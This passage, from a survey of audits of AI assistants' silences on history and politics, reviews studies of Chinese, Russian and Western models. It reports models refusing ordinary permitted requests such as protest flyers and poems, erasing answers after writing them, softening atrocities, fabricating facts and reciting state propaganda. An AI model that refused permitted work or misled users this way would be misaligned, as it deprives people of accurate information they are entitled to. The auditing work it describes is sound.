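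Qiu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1's visible reasoning with its answers. The model gave an error or an empty reply on only 12 of the 646 topics (1.9%). On another 72 (about 11%), its reasoning contained words from the topic but its answer contained none. Those answers moved away from the subject, but the model may have had little information about it, since reasoning that merely restated the question would contain the same words.

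Qiu and colleagues gave the model's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, had it write an answer from that reasoning, and compared the result with the original answer. The original answers often lacked words such as "transparency" and "fact", though the second model may have added some of these itself. The comparison also cannot detect an omission when the model leaves a fact out of both its reasoning and its answer. The team suspects this happened with history, where about a quarter of the topics showed censorship but the two sets of answers were similar.

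Asking in another language provides further evidence. When Frank tested GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, it answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately and in detail in English but refused some questions on the same topics in Chinese. A model can have trouble recalling in Chinese what it learned in English, but that would more naturally lead to a vague or wrong answer than a refusal. Some refusals, however, result from ignorance. Noels and colleagues found that the judge sometimes counted a reply as a refusal when the model had said it did not know the person.

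Dai and colleagues asked models to repeat text supplied in the request, which largely ruled out ignorance as a reason for refusing. For example, a model asked to repeat a page about a massacre already has the facts in front of it. The models they tested refused to repeat between 1.2% and 3.9% of pages on average. This method measures whether a model will reproduce a text, so it can't show what the model would leave out of its own answers.

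### Testing the product people use

Most auditors use an API, a connection that lets a program send questions directly to a model, because typing thousands of questions into an app is slow. But the app may give different replies. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the app. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and agreement between repeated replies was 2.1 points higher. Changing the API's settings did not reliably remove the difference.

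Those tests covered general knowledge, reasoning and social bias, not history, and the companies don't reveal whether exactly the same model serves both routes. The difference could be larger for silence, since a filter that deletes an answer from the screen may exist only in the app. Lipphardt and colleagues compared DeepSeek's API with a copy on their own server, but their abstract and results section contradict each other on which restricted more replies.

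Wang and colleagues asked the app at most 150 questions every three hours to avoid being blocked. At that rate, asking 100 questions 100 times each in five languages would take about six weeks.

The system may change during an audit. Dai and colleagues repeat their test every two weeks, and in August 2025 they saw a substantial rise in GPT-4.1's refusals to repeat pages related to Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse pages about abortion pills. OpenAI had announced neither change. Auditors who collect replies for six weeks could combine answers from before and after such a change without noticing, unless they date each reply and repeat some early questions at the end.

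## What audits of Chinese-made assistants found

Much of the research on silence in AI assistants concerns Chinese models, whose developers have to follow published rules on political content. The most detailed comparison with models from elsewhere comes from Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They used 145 questions about Chinese politics, nearly all beginning "Please tell me about", from three sources:

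- events that censors had removed from Chinese social media;
- events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022;
- pages of the Chinese-language Wikipedia that China had blocked one by one before it blocked the whole site in 2015.

Most of the questions concern subjects that the Chinese authorities are known to suppress, so the results do not show how often the models refuse questions about China in general.

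Pan and Xu tested four Chinese models and five American ones. Seven date from 2023, and DeepSeek and GPT-4o are from 2025. They asked each model all 145 questions in random order, in 100 separate conversations, giving 14,500 replies per model (somewhat fewer for Baidu's Ernie Bot). A reply counted as a refusal if it was at most 100 characters long and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This method agreed with human and AI judges more than 90% of the time. The phrases also included "I do not know", so the count may include some honest admissions of ignorance.

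The table shows the results for questions in Chinese. The ranges cover different settings for how random a model's replies are.

| Model | Refusals | Average length of other replies, in characters | Completely inaccurate replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 337 | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 386 to 425 | about 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | 244 to 251 | 18% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 447 | about 9% |
| Llama 2 (two versions) | 1.3% and 2.8% | 318 and 328 | not scored |
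| GPT-4 | about 2% | 382 to 390 | about 10% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 513 to 518 | 6% to 7% |
| GPT-4o | 0% to 0.1% | 965 to 998 | 8% |

The range of 30% to 60% that CEIAS gives for the Chinese models' refusals in this study leaves out ChatGLM.

Pan and Xu conclude that the Chinese models wrote shorter answers even when they did not refuse. This is true on average, but GPT-4o accounts for much of the difference, and DeepSeek's answers were about as long as GPT-4's. Comparing each model's answers across sets of questions is more revealing. In a supplement, Pan and Xu give separate figures for 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. DeepSeek's answers averaged about 590 characters on those questions and about 405 on the full set, which is roughly 30% shorter. GPT-4o's answers were only about 12% shorter on the full set.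 Because the full set includes the 30 less sensitive questions, DeepSeek's answers to the remaining questions must have been more than 30% shorter.

### Refutation, avoidance and fabrication

Pan and Xu called a reply completely inaccurate if it lacked the key parts of a correct answer. For example, a reply about Gao Yu had to state that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. The scoring matched human judgments 83% of the time. It could detect only severe omissions, since a reply that gave only Gao's profession and arrest would pass.

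BaiChuan's rate of inaccuracy was low partly because it refused so often. Completely inaccurate replies made up 8% of all its replies, but about a fifth of those that weren't refusals. DeepSeek refused 36% of the time and was completely inaccurate another 22%, so only about 42% of its replies contained the key facts.

The inaccurate replies followed three patterns. In one, *refutation*, the model disputes the question's premise. When Pan and Xu asked about "the pro-democracy activist Wei Jingsheng", a Chinese model replied that no official information in China indicated that he was one. It added that everyone should obey the law and protect social stability.

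*Avoidance* is what the earlier sections call omission. When asked about internet censorship in China, a model left out the Great Firewall and other means of censorship. It wrote instead that the government manages the internet lawfully to create "a clean space" for the public.

In *fabrication*, the model invents an answer. Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize after the Chinese government imprisoned him for calling for political reform. A Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology, even though the question had identified him as a peace prize winner.

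Fabrication is the hardest of the three to attribute to a company's decision. Pan and Xu note that a model may also invent an answer because it had little training data on the subject, and Chinese censors have removed a lot of text about Liu. Whatever the cause, a reader who believes a fabricated answer is worse off than one whose question the assistant refused to answer.

### Why the Chinese models refused more

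Pan and Xu tested several explanations other than government rules. If censored training data in Chinese were the main cause, the models should refuse much less often in English. All of them refused less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

The Chinese and English versions of a question were not always equivalent, however. In Pan and Xu's supplement, the Chinese questions ask about the "June Fourth incident" and the "three years of difficulty", while the English ones ask about the 1989 "protests and massacre" and the "Great Chinese Famine". The blunter English wording may have caused some refusals, in which case the true difference between languages is larger than the study found.

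Chinese companies might also have had weaker technology, or customers who wanted other things from an assistant. Either would lead to poor results on every subject, but the Chinese models refused far fewer of the 30 less sensitive questions. This is good evidence against general weakness. It is weaker evidence against gaps in the training data, because Chinese training data probably covers those 30 subjects well. Pan and Xu had used Baidu to check that information on them was available in China. However, a model that lacks data on a subject is more likely to guess than to apologise.

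The timing also fits the idea that regulation increases refusals. The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused much less often than the three later Chinese models. But this is only one model, and Pan and Xu suggest that its academic origins may explain the difference.

They compared finished models, each at one point in time, and could not observe the same model developed with and without the rules, so they do not claim that the rules caused the refusals. They conclude that regulation may be an important factor and that training data and engineering choices probably contribute too.

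Their figures may also understate what users of the apps experience, because they sent the questions through APIs. When they tried the apps by hand, Ernie Bot responded to certain questions by suggesting a new topic and then erased the previous conversation. Harmless questions could also trigger refusals. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby rock inscription praises Mao Zedong.

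### Newer models refuse less and recite more

Most of the models in that study are now obsolete. In 2026, Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, asked Chinese and other models hundreds of questions about sensitive subjects. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports that most of the recent Chinese models now rarely refuse and often endorse the Chinese government's position instead, but DeepSeek's latest model still refuses often.

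Some Chinese models also criticise the government. When Vals AI asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash, from China's Zhipu, answered "Yes" and cited extensive documentation by the United Nations and others. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated Communist Party narratives. Results could change substantially when Ozerov required a yes-or-no answer, and the models then reasoned more often about what answer the test expected. Multiple-choice scores may therefore poorly predict the longer answers that users read.

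In Aleph Alpha's September 2026 test of 967 sensitive questions, six Chinese models gave balanced answers to between 17% and 41%, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for the French model Mistral Small. The test found the same exception. According to Jarvis AI, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions.

Aleph Alpha has a commercial interest in a wide gap between Chinese and other models, and it chose the questions by hand and used an automated judge. Claude and Mistral don't have to satisfy Chinese regulators, yet their scores were 22 points apart, so other factors can also affect scores. Even so, the best Chinese model scored 29 points below Claude. Aleph Alpha has published its method and sample answers, which others can check.

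DeepSeek V4 Pro's refusal rate depends heavily on what it is asked. In *Model Audit*, which compared answers in Chinese and English, Waight and colleagues found that it refused 22.5% of the questions in at least one language, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%. Many of these refusals concerned leaders of other countries, whom DeepSeek's developer has no obvious legal reason to protect.

*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that the company Interpretic AI put Pan and Xu's questions to Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese. Another language model judged 98 of the 113 answers on sensitive subjects (87%) to be censored. After Interpretic edited Qwen's parameters to remove the censorship, the number fell to four.

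The 87% figure is not comparable with Pan and Xu's refusal rates, because a judge can also count answers that aren't refusals as censored. Interpretic distributes the edited model, so it benefits from a large improvement, and it has not disclosed which model judged the answers or whether anyone checked them. If the edit added no new facts, the improvement suggests that Qwen already contained information that it left out of its answers. But Interpretic warns that a substantive answer is not necessarily correct, so some of the information in the edited model's answers may be made up.

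### Official positions in answers about other countries

In the CEIAS study, four Chinese models answered questions about 37 countries and territories in April 2026, and Claude scored each answer for how much it turned to China. The study shows that models can recite even when the question is about another country. Asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 began with Australia's commitment to peace, then moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party and never explained Australia's view.

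CEIAS flagged 551 English answers in which material about China had displaced the subject. In about 68% of them, the model barely discussed the country in the question. On questions about political opposition, Kimi failed in this way for 69% of countries, but DeepSeek V3.2 did so for only 19%.

Taiwan was a special case because about 81% of the 160 answers about it contained substantial official content, even when the question had nothing to do with politics. Qwen, for example, introduced Taiwan's national cuisine by stating that the island is an inalienable part of China.

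The study has limits. Its author asked each question once in each language, through OpenRouter, which may send requests to different providers. Some providers may use altered versions of a model or add their own instructions.

### The language of the question

CEIAS found a much larger effect of language than Pan and Xu did. On its ten most sensitive topics, 24% of English replies and 59% of Chinese replies gave material about China instead of an answer.

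| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

The two studies can both be right. Pan and Xu compared refusals by older models, whereas CEIAS measured how often newer models inserted official positions. Inserting official positions may depend more on language than refusing does. GLM-5 appeared to have little wrong with it in English, which shows the risk of testing only in that language.

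A model can refuse less often in Chinese but give worse answers. Willison (2024) quotes a test in which Alibaba's Qwen 2 refused over 80% less often in Chinese than in English. Its replies varied wildly in tone, and some contained lectures or nationalist propaganda.

Differences between languages are hard to interpret because translation can change a question's meaning. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM*, Amed and Knockel (2025) avoided this problem by comparing models' responses to the same Chinese prompts in two scripts. Mainland China uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use Traditional ones. A detector they designed found more signs of Chinese censorship in responses to the Simplified prompts.

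Training data is a likely reason, since most text in Simplified characters comes from the mainland, where censorship is much stricter. Ozerov found a similar but small difference in the free-form answers of newer models.

A second possible reason is that a model treats the language of a question as a clue to where the user is and what kind of answer is suitable there. To test this, Ozerov kept the question the same but told the models that a company in a particular country was using them. Chinese models generally leaned less towards China's official positions when the company was in the United States. Better training data would not remove this adjustment, because the model can already give the other answer.

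### Tiananmen, the Cultural Revolution and Hong Kong

Most of these scores combine questions about history with questions about current politics, and results can differ between the two. Pan and Xu's supplement breaks down refusals by subject. BaiChuan refused questions about democratic movements most often, a category that includes the 1989 Tiananmen protests and "tank man". Ethnic issues came next, followed by protests and associations. It refused very few questions about Chinese leaders or about "tragic historical events", which include the Great Leap Forward, the famine that followed it and the Cultural Revolution. The other Chinese models showed much the same pattern.

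The Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 killed many more people than the army did in Beijing in 1989, so the number of deaths does not explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that in 1981 the Party formally condemned the Cultural Revolution as a grave error for which Mao was chiefly responsible. Schools and newspapers in China can repeat that judgement, and so can a model. The authorities rarely allow public discussion of the 1989 killings, so a model has little approved material about them to repeat.

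A low refusal rate does not show that the answers were complete. Pan and Xu do not report accuracy by subject, and a reply about the "three years of difficulty" could leave out the tens of millions of deaths without counting as a refusal. Their group of tragic events has only seven questions, including one about the 1911 Revolution, which the Party celebrates. Qiu and colleagues' comparison of DeepSeek's reasoning with its answers also relies on few cases, since a quarter of its 19 historical topics is only about five.

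None of Pan and Xu's 145 questions is directly about the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, when police used tear gas and rubber bullets against crowds protesting a bill to allow extradition to mainland China. The closest are about the Occupy movement of 2014 and the security law that Beijing imposed in 2020. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) covers research in which Alibaba's Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests. State media covered the protests at length but portrayed them as foreign-backed riots. A model trained on this coverage could discuss the protests and still omit what the police did.

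CBS News describes Qwen as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square". That probably understates what the model has learned, since Qwen3 occasionally gave Casademunt and colleagues correct answers about the protests.

The scoring in the CEIAS study recorded only whether an answer about another country's past turned to China, not whether it was accurate, so the clear answers may have been incomplete. An answer on Indonesia's history that left out the mass killings of 1965 and 1966 would have received a perfect score.

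### Chinese models in products abroad

Anyone can download many of these models, so people outside China can use them without opening a Chinese app. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, gives figures from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. People and programs downloaded Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months, compared with 418 million downloads for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Developers have built over 300,000 other models from Qwen.

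Zhang's article appeared in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the success of Chinese technology, although the download figures come from an American company. Download counts don't show how many people use a model, since an automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times and a single copy may serve millions of people. Adoption also varies by country. CBS News names Airbnb and Uber among the American companies that use Qwen, whereas *Trotz Spitzenleistung* (2026) reports that Chinese models play no role for German companies, which mainly use American products.

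A downloaded model keeps at least some of its censorship. Ito and Takaguchi (2025) note in *Exporting Ideologies via AI* that developers have produced many models by training Chinese ones further. Ozerov found that some models derived from Qwen endorsed official positions less often, though the original lean could still reappear. This lean also tended to weaken when a Chinese model ran inside software for coding agents.

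European providers also sell access to Chinese models. Mendès France collected more than 4,400 answers on subjects sensitive to Beijing from models these providers offer. GLM, which Mistral offers alongside its own models, responded with propaganda or a refusal 64% of the time in Chinese and 47% in English. A customer who chose a French company to avoid Chinese influence could still receive those answers.

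How much this affects historical knowledge depends on what people use the products for. A traveller asking Airbnb's customer service about a refund is unlikely to ask about 1989. Pan and Xu mention GeoGPT, an assistant for geologists built on Qwen, which raised fears of censorship although few of its users would ask it about political history. A general assistant or homework tool built on the same model would pose a greater risk, but download counts do not distinguish between these uses.

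People who use such a product do not necessarily learn which model it runs on or what that model may leave out. The French government's Albert API, which public bodies use to build their own AI tools, handles over 100,000 requests a week. Mendès France (2026) reports in *Le « prompt power » chinois, épisode 2* that the service offered two Chinese models in October 2026. The page for DeepSeek V4 Flash carried a warning to developers that the model might censor some answers, but the page for Qwen3-Coder did not.

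## What audits of other assistants found

Auditors who test American, European and Russian assistants on history mostly look for distorted or wrong answers. They rarely count refusals as systematically as Pan and Xu did for Chinese models. Much of the evidence on silence therefore comes from comparing answers with a reference account and noting what is missing.

### Softened accounts of contested events

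In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, a collection they call HistoricalMisinfo. They wrote two short accounts of each event, one that follows mainstream scholarship and one that gives the version a government or political movement has promoted. For the Holocaust, the second account is the deniers' claim that no systematic extermination took place.

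People ask for history in many forms, so the team had a language model turn each event into 11 kinds of request, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post. They put these 5,500 neutral requests to five small or medium-sized models. Three other models judged by majority vote whether each answer was closer to the scholarly account. The team then repeated the test with requests that openly asked for the revisionist version. The table shows how many answers failed to match the scholarly account.

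| Model | Neutral requests | Requests for the revisionist version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

The second column of figures mainly shows that the models do as users ask. The first column is more relevant to silence, because those users wanted an accurate account. The French model did worst, below both Chinese models, but it has only 7 billion parameters and they have 32 billion, so its size may explain its result better than its origin does.

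The judges also sorted the failed answers by type. Few of them presented the revisionist version as true (0.8% to 4.2%, depending on the model). The most common failure overall was to mention the event but omit or soften its worst facts, for example by calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict". Such answers made up 54.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures, or roughly 6% of all its answers. For Mistral-7B, they made up about 14% of all answers. Grok-3-mini more often treated the two accounts as equally valid.

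These percentages do not directly measure how often answers left out facts. An answer could fail for using a euphemism even if it omitted nothing, and the judges were told to pass answers without dates or exact numbers as long as the atrocity and its perpetrators were clear.

Failure rates varied widely with the form of the request. They were highest for social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and lowest for fact checks, database records and textbook chapters. A 280-character post has little room for detail, but enough to state who killed whom. The debate results are harder to interpret because those requests called for a paragraph on each side, so a model that supplied both without a conclusion could fail for doing what the user wanted.

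One request was for a museum label about a major industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957. The accident was the Kyshtym disaster, in which a tank of nuclear waste exploded and contaminated villages in the Urals. The Soviet authorities hid it. The model instead described a burst dam that never existed. A visitor who read the label would not learn about the radiation or have any reason to suspect that something was missing.

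Seven countries supply 84% of the events. Among these, Guinea had the highest failure rate, at 38.4%, compared with 22.1% for North Korea, 17.8% for China, 12.2% for Russia and the Soviet Union, and 11.4% for Germany. Ortu and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to adopt other versions of events when good documentation in English is scarce. Much of the Guinean material concerns the rule of Ahmed Sékou Touré, whose government promoted its own account of its policies, so official text may also make up a large share of the little documentation available. The rates for most other countries come from too few events to be reliable. Iran's rate, the highest at 52.7%, comes from a single event.

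The ranking of the models is more reliable than the percentages. All three judges put Grok-3-mini first and Mistral-7B last, but one judge failed 8% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers and another failed 28%. Five people rated a sample of 30 answers, and the judges' majority verdict agreed with theirs 86% of the time. No professional historian helped write the accounts or score the answers. The models tested are weaker than the best current ones, which may make fewer of these mistakes.

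### Famous and lesser-known massacres

Comparing Guinea with Germany mixes differences between countries with differences in how well known the events are. Auditing answers about atrocities within one country avoids part of this problem. *High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026) examines chatbot answers about the killings of Jews, Poles and Ukrainians in Ukraine during the Second World War. In September 2023, the researchers typed 74 questions into ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat in English, Ukrainian and Russian. They compared the 666 replies with reference answers based on work by Western and Ukrainian experts.

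Even the best combinations of chatbot and language fully matched the reference answers only about half the time. Bard in Russian and Bing Chat in Ukrainian did so about 30% of the time or less. For general questions about the Holocaust in Ukraine, Bard and ChatGPT reached about 70% in English. They were usually accurate about Babyn Yar, the ravine in Kyiv where the Germans shot about 33,000 Jews in September 1941. Accuracy was lower for less famous killings that year, such as the pogrom in Lviv and the massacre in the town of Liubar.

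Questions about atrocities against Ukrainians tended to get the worst answers. ChatGPT answered none of them fully correctly in Ukrainian, the language of many of the victims' descendants, but did substantially better in other languages.

Some of the missing answers were refusals, and the researchers attribute Bard's to its safeguards. Bing Chat's replies were more often irrelevant, apparently because it did not process the question correctly, especially in Ukrainian. A false statement can also hide other events, as when Bard described the Lviv pogrom as the only time Ukrainians took part in killing Jews.

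The chatbots also differed in which atrocities they presented as morally important. In English, more than 80% of Bard's answers about particular massacres of Poles included a moral comment, such as a reminder to learn from the event. Such comments were about a quarter as common in Russian. The language of the question can thus affect Trouillot's fourth moment of silence, the judgement of significance, even if the answers in both languages state the same facts.

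*Misinformation in Chatbot Responses about the Holocaust and Ukraine* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk in which Makhortykh presented an audit of the same chatbots from the same month. None of the chatbots mentioned that the Kremlin uses this history as propaganda. That isn't an omission when someone asks how many people died at Babyn Yar, but it probably is when they ask whether most Ukrainians were Nazi collaborators.

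The researchers asked each question once in each language, so chance affects individual results. Bard and Bing Chat have since become Gemini and Copilot, and their current versions may answer very differently.

A later test with more capable models found far fewer errors but a similar pattern. In November 2024, Ulloa and colleagues asked five models questions based on denialist claims about the Holocaust, the genocide of the Tutsi in Rwanda, the Cambodian genocide and the Holodomor, the famine that killed millions of Ukrainians under Stalin. Of 370 yes-or-no answers, 37 were wrong, 20 of them about Cambodia. In Khmer, 18 of 55 answers about Cambodia were wrong (33%), compared with 2 of 45 in English (4%).

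Mixtral, an older model from Mistral, could not handle Khmer and sometimes replied with unrelated words such as "Angkor Wat". When the team repeated the test four months later, six of its wrong answers had become correct. Other models made more believable mistakes. Claude wrote in Khmer that the term "genocide" was not entirely accurate because the Khmer Rouge had not set out to kill a specific ethnic group. But an international tribunal in Cambodia had ruled that the Khmer Rouge committed genocide against the ethnic Vietnamese and the Cham, a Muslim minority. Several answers omitted or downplayed that ruling.

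A lack of text in a language does not always produce such errors. Only 0.44% of web content is in Ukrainian, but the models answered questions about the Holodomor almost as well in Ukrainian as in English. Ukrainian still has nearly four times as much web text as Khmer, and foreign scholars and governments have written extensively about the famine.

Assistants can also give thin answers on well-documented subjects. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, asked five early chatbots "Did the Holocaust happen?" ADL's *AI Chatbots* reports that none denied it. The report says Gemini listed evidence and explained why denial is wrong, but it calls Claude's answer "rather paltry". Claude's developer had access to a vast literature on the Holocaust, so the short reply probably reflects how the model had learned to answer. However, ADL asked only a handful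 of questions, and those versions are long out of date.

### Who gets the credit in each language

If a model includes a fact in one language but leaves it out in another, it has the fact but doesn't always produce it. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, measured this with disputes over who invented or discovered something. Russia, for instance, credits Alexander Popov with inventing the radio and honours him every year on Radio Day, while elsewhere the credit usually goes to the Italian Guglielmo Marconi.

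In June 2026 the team asked 11 models from the United States, China and France about 21 such disputes, in 12 languages. They repeated each question five times and got 75,896 usable answers. A language model recorded the inventors named in each answer.

| Inventor and claim | Named in own country's language | Named in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Popov, radio | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng, printing with movable type | 98% | 79% |
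| Santos-Dumont, aeroplane | 81% | 66% |
| Meucci, telephone | 89% | 83% |
| Wright brothers, aeroplane | 99% | 98% |
| Newton, calculus | 100% | 100% |

The models named the most famous English-speaking inventors almost regardless of the language of the question, but whether they named other inventors depended more on it. Someone who asks in English is therefore likely to hear about the Wright brothers but may not hear about Alberto Santos-Dumont, the Brazilian who flew in Paris in 1906, while someone who asks in Portuguese will usually hear about both.

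Complete omission of rivals was less common. In 4.6% of all answers, the model presented one person as the settled inventor and mentioned no one else. The rate was 23.6% for insulin, where the Canadian Frederick Banting overshadows the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu, and 0.8% for the radio. When users asked only who invented something, 11.2% of answers left out every rival, compared with 3.1% when users named two candidates in the question. Users who have never heard of Paulescu cannot name him, so this effect helps them least.

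Guey and colleagues tested several explanations for the language effect. Answers in an inventor's own language were slightly shorter than others, so the models did not name more people in that language simply by writing more. The effect was stronger for inventors whom their countries commemorate with holidays, stamps or museums, but Choe Yun-ui, a Korean pioneer of metal type with no recorded commemoration, gained 11 percentage points in Korean. The length of an inventor's Wikipedia article in each language explained little of the effect. The team suspects the cause is the wider body of text in each language, which they could not measure.

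The models almost always replied in the language of the question, so the study can't separate the effect of asking in Russian from the effect of answering in Russian. Its subjects are relatively harmless, since few governments would punish a company for crediting Marconi. The results therefore show that large differences between languages can arise without censorship.

Answers on more political subjects can differ in a similar way. When the ADL asked Gemini whether the Iranian state spreads antisemitism, the English answer was that it does so systematically, according to human rights organisations and other bodies. The Persian answer was only that many observers believe the boundary between criticism of Israel and antisemitic tropes is "sometimes blurred" in official media. Iranians who read only Persian would get the weaker account of their own government.

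### Colonial history and subjects without an audit

Pelevina and Mervaala found that ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Mistral's chatbot mentioned the Nordic countries' colonial past only when asked about it. They questioned the chatbots in Finnish, Swedish and English between August 2025 and January 2026. When asked who the main colonial powers in the region were, all three chatbots named the Nordic states. The chatbots also described the colonisation of Greenland and of Sápmi, the Sámi homeland, and policies that forced the Sámi to assimilate.

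Sámi perspectives almost disappeared when the questions concerned NATO or the oil industry and did not mention Indigenous peoples. The chatbots largely repeated the companies' story of steady progress when asked about the "responsibility" of Norway's oil industry or Finland's forestry industry, and barely mentioned past damage. Even the answers about colonialism were mostly short lists of states and policies, with little on how the colonised saw events. DeepSeek gave the most detail and was the only one to mention groups that had resisted. Its developer has no political reason to protect the Nordic states, but the study cannot show that this explains the difference.

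Pelevina and Mervaala's study is good evidence that this kind of omission occurs, but it can't be used to estimate how often, because they changed their questions as they went and did not score the answers against a fixed list of facts.

*Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) reports experts' ratings of eight free chatbots on 30 subjects in 15 countries, using a scale from 1 to 5. Subjects involving historical memory or corruption averaged 3.98, compared with 4.13 for social policy. The difference is small, and the first category combines historical subjects such as Argentina's military dictatorship with present-day bribery. The experts' comments are more informative. On historical subjects, the main weakness they noted was that answers underrepresented some perspectives and unresolved disputes.

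In Canada, for example, the chatbots mentioned the residential schools that took Indigenous children from their families, but did not consistently name particular First Nations or recent court cases. On West Papua, which Indonesia took over in the 1960s, they often wrote of "long-standing tensions" and did not fully convey the allegations of abuse by security forces. Such answers resemble the softened accounts in HistoricalMisinfo because readers learn that there is a conflict but not what people have done to one another.

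There appears to be no published audit devoted to how assistants describe the Armenian genocide or the Nakba, both of which are bitterly contested. The Ottoman Empire killed up to 1.5 million Armenians, and Turkey denies that this was genocide. The Nakba was the flight and expulsion of about 700,000 Palestinians in 1948. Ortu and colleagues left Turkey out of HistoricalMisinfo because they felt that other events already represented genocide denial, and the collection has no entries for Israel or the Palestinian territories.

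It also has only three events from India and none from Pakistan, so it can reveal little about the Partition of 1947, when up to two million people died as British India split in two. It has two events each from the United States and Britain and none from France or Belgium, so it leaves most of the violence of European empires untested.

The lack of an audit doesn't show whether assistants answer these questions well or badly. Bard's 2023 block on questions about Israel and Palestine is weak evidence of how current products describe the Nakba. Comparisons between countries are limited because researchers have tested assistants far more often on what China and Russia want to suppress than on what Turkey, Israel, India or the former colonial powers might prefer to forget.

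### Refusals about Putin and Bucha

The clearest refusals outside China concern Russia. Urman and Makhortykh (2025), in *The silence of the LLMs*, asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Bard about Russian politics in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Bard consistently refused questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian, even when the information was available through Google Search. Putin has led Russia since the end of 1999, so refusing to discuss him also withholds much of the country's recent history, including the second Chechen war and the annexation of Crimea.

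Bard's refusals generally matched censorship guidelines that the Russian authorities had issued, according to data leaked from Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine. This does not show that Google had seen the guidelines or tried to follow them. A filter designed to stop Bard from making false statements about powerful people could produce some of the same refusals, though such a filter would presumably work in every language.

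Weakness in Russian may also have contributed. *In Generative AI we Trust* (2023) tested whether ChatGPT and Bing Chat could judge if political claims were true, and found more non-answers in Russian and Ukrainian than in English. The Kremlin's wishes are unlikely to explain the non-answers in Ukrainian.

Whatever the cause, the result favoured the Russian government. Bard was more likely than the other chatbots to make false claims about the government's opponents, such as Alexei Navalny. A user who got no information about Putin could therefore still be given false claims about his critics. When Urman and Makhortykh later tested Gemini, it still restricted more political information than Google had officially confirmed.

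Yandex's own assistant, Alice, provides stronger evidence of deliberate censorship. In research published in January 2026, Ihor Samokhodskyi, the founder of the research group Policy Genome, asked Alice and five other assistants seven questions about the war in Ukraine. One was about the massacre in Bucha, a town near Kyiv where Russian forces killed hundreds of civilians in March 2022. Russian officials claim Ukraine staged the massacre. In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Samokhodskyi (2026) describes a video he recorded of Alice writing a truthful answer about it and then replacing that answer with a refusal.

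A separate filter is the most likely explanation, as with DeepSeek's vanishing answer about feminist posts. Yandex had an obvious reason to install one because it operates under Russian laws that punish what the state calls false information about its army.

When asked in English, Alice refused 86% of the questions, probably six of the seven. In Russian it refused none, but 86% of its answers endorsed Kremlin propaganda. The refusal on the video therefore probably answered a question in a language other than Russian. Russian speakers, who make up most of Alice's users, would see a confident false account with no sign that anything was missing.

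DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian but used the Kremlin's terms, such as "special military operation" for the invasion, in 29% of its Russian answers. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok never endorsed propaganda outright and were right 86% to 95% of the time. In 5% to 19% of cases, they presented an established fact as a matter of perspective. One replied that who provoked the war "depends on one's perspective". With seven questions per language, one more or fewer such answer would noticeably change these percentages.

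### Flyers and poems about today's rulers

In July 2026, the Oversight Board, the independently run body funded by Meta whose test Forbes México covered, published a much larger study of refusals, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* The study compares five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that don't (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States). Researchers asked ten models to write a protest flyer and a satirical poem about leaders and institutions in each place. They asked in English from Australia, where no law prevented the models from complying. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of requests about the freer ones.

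| Model | Refusals, freer places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

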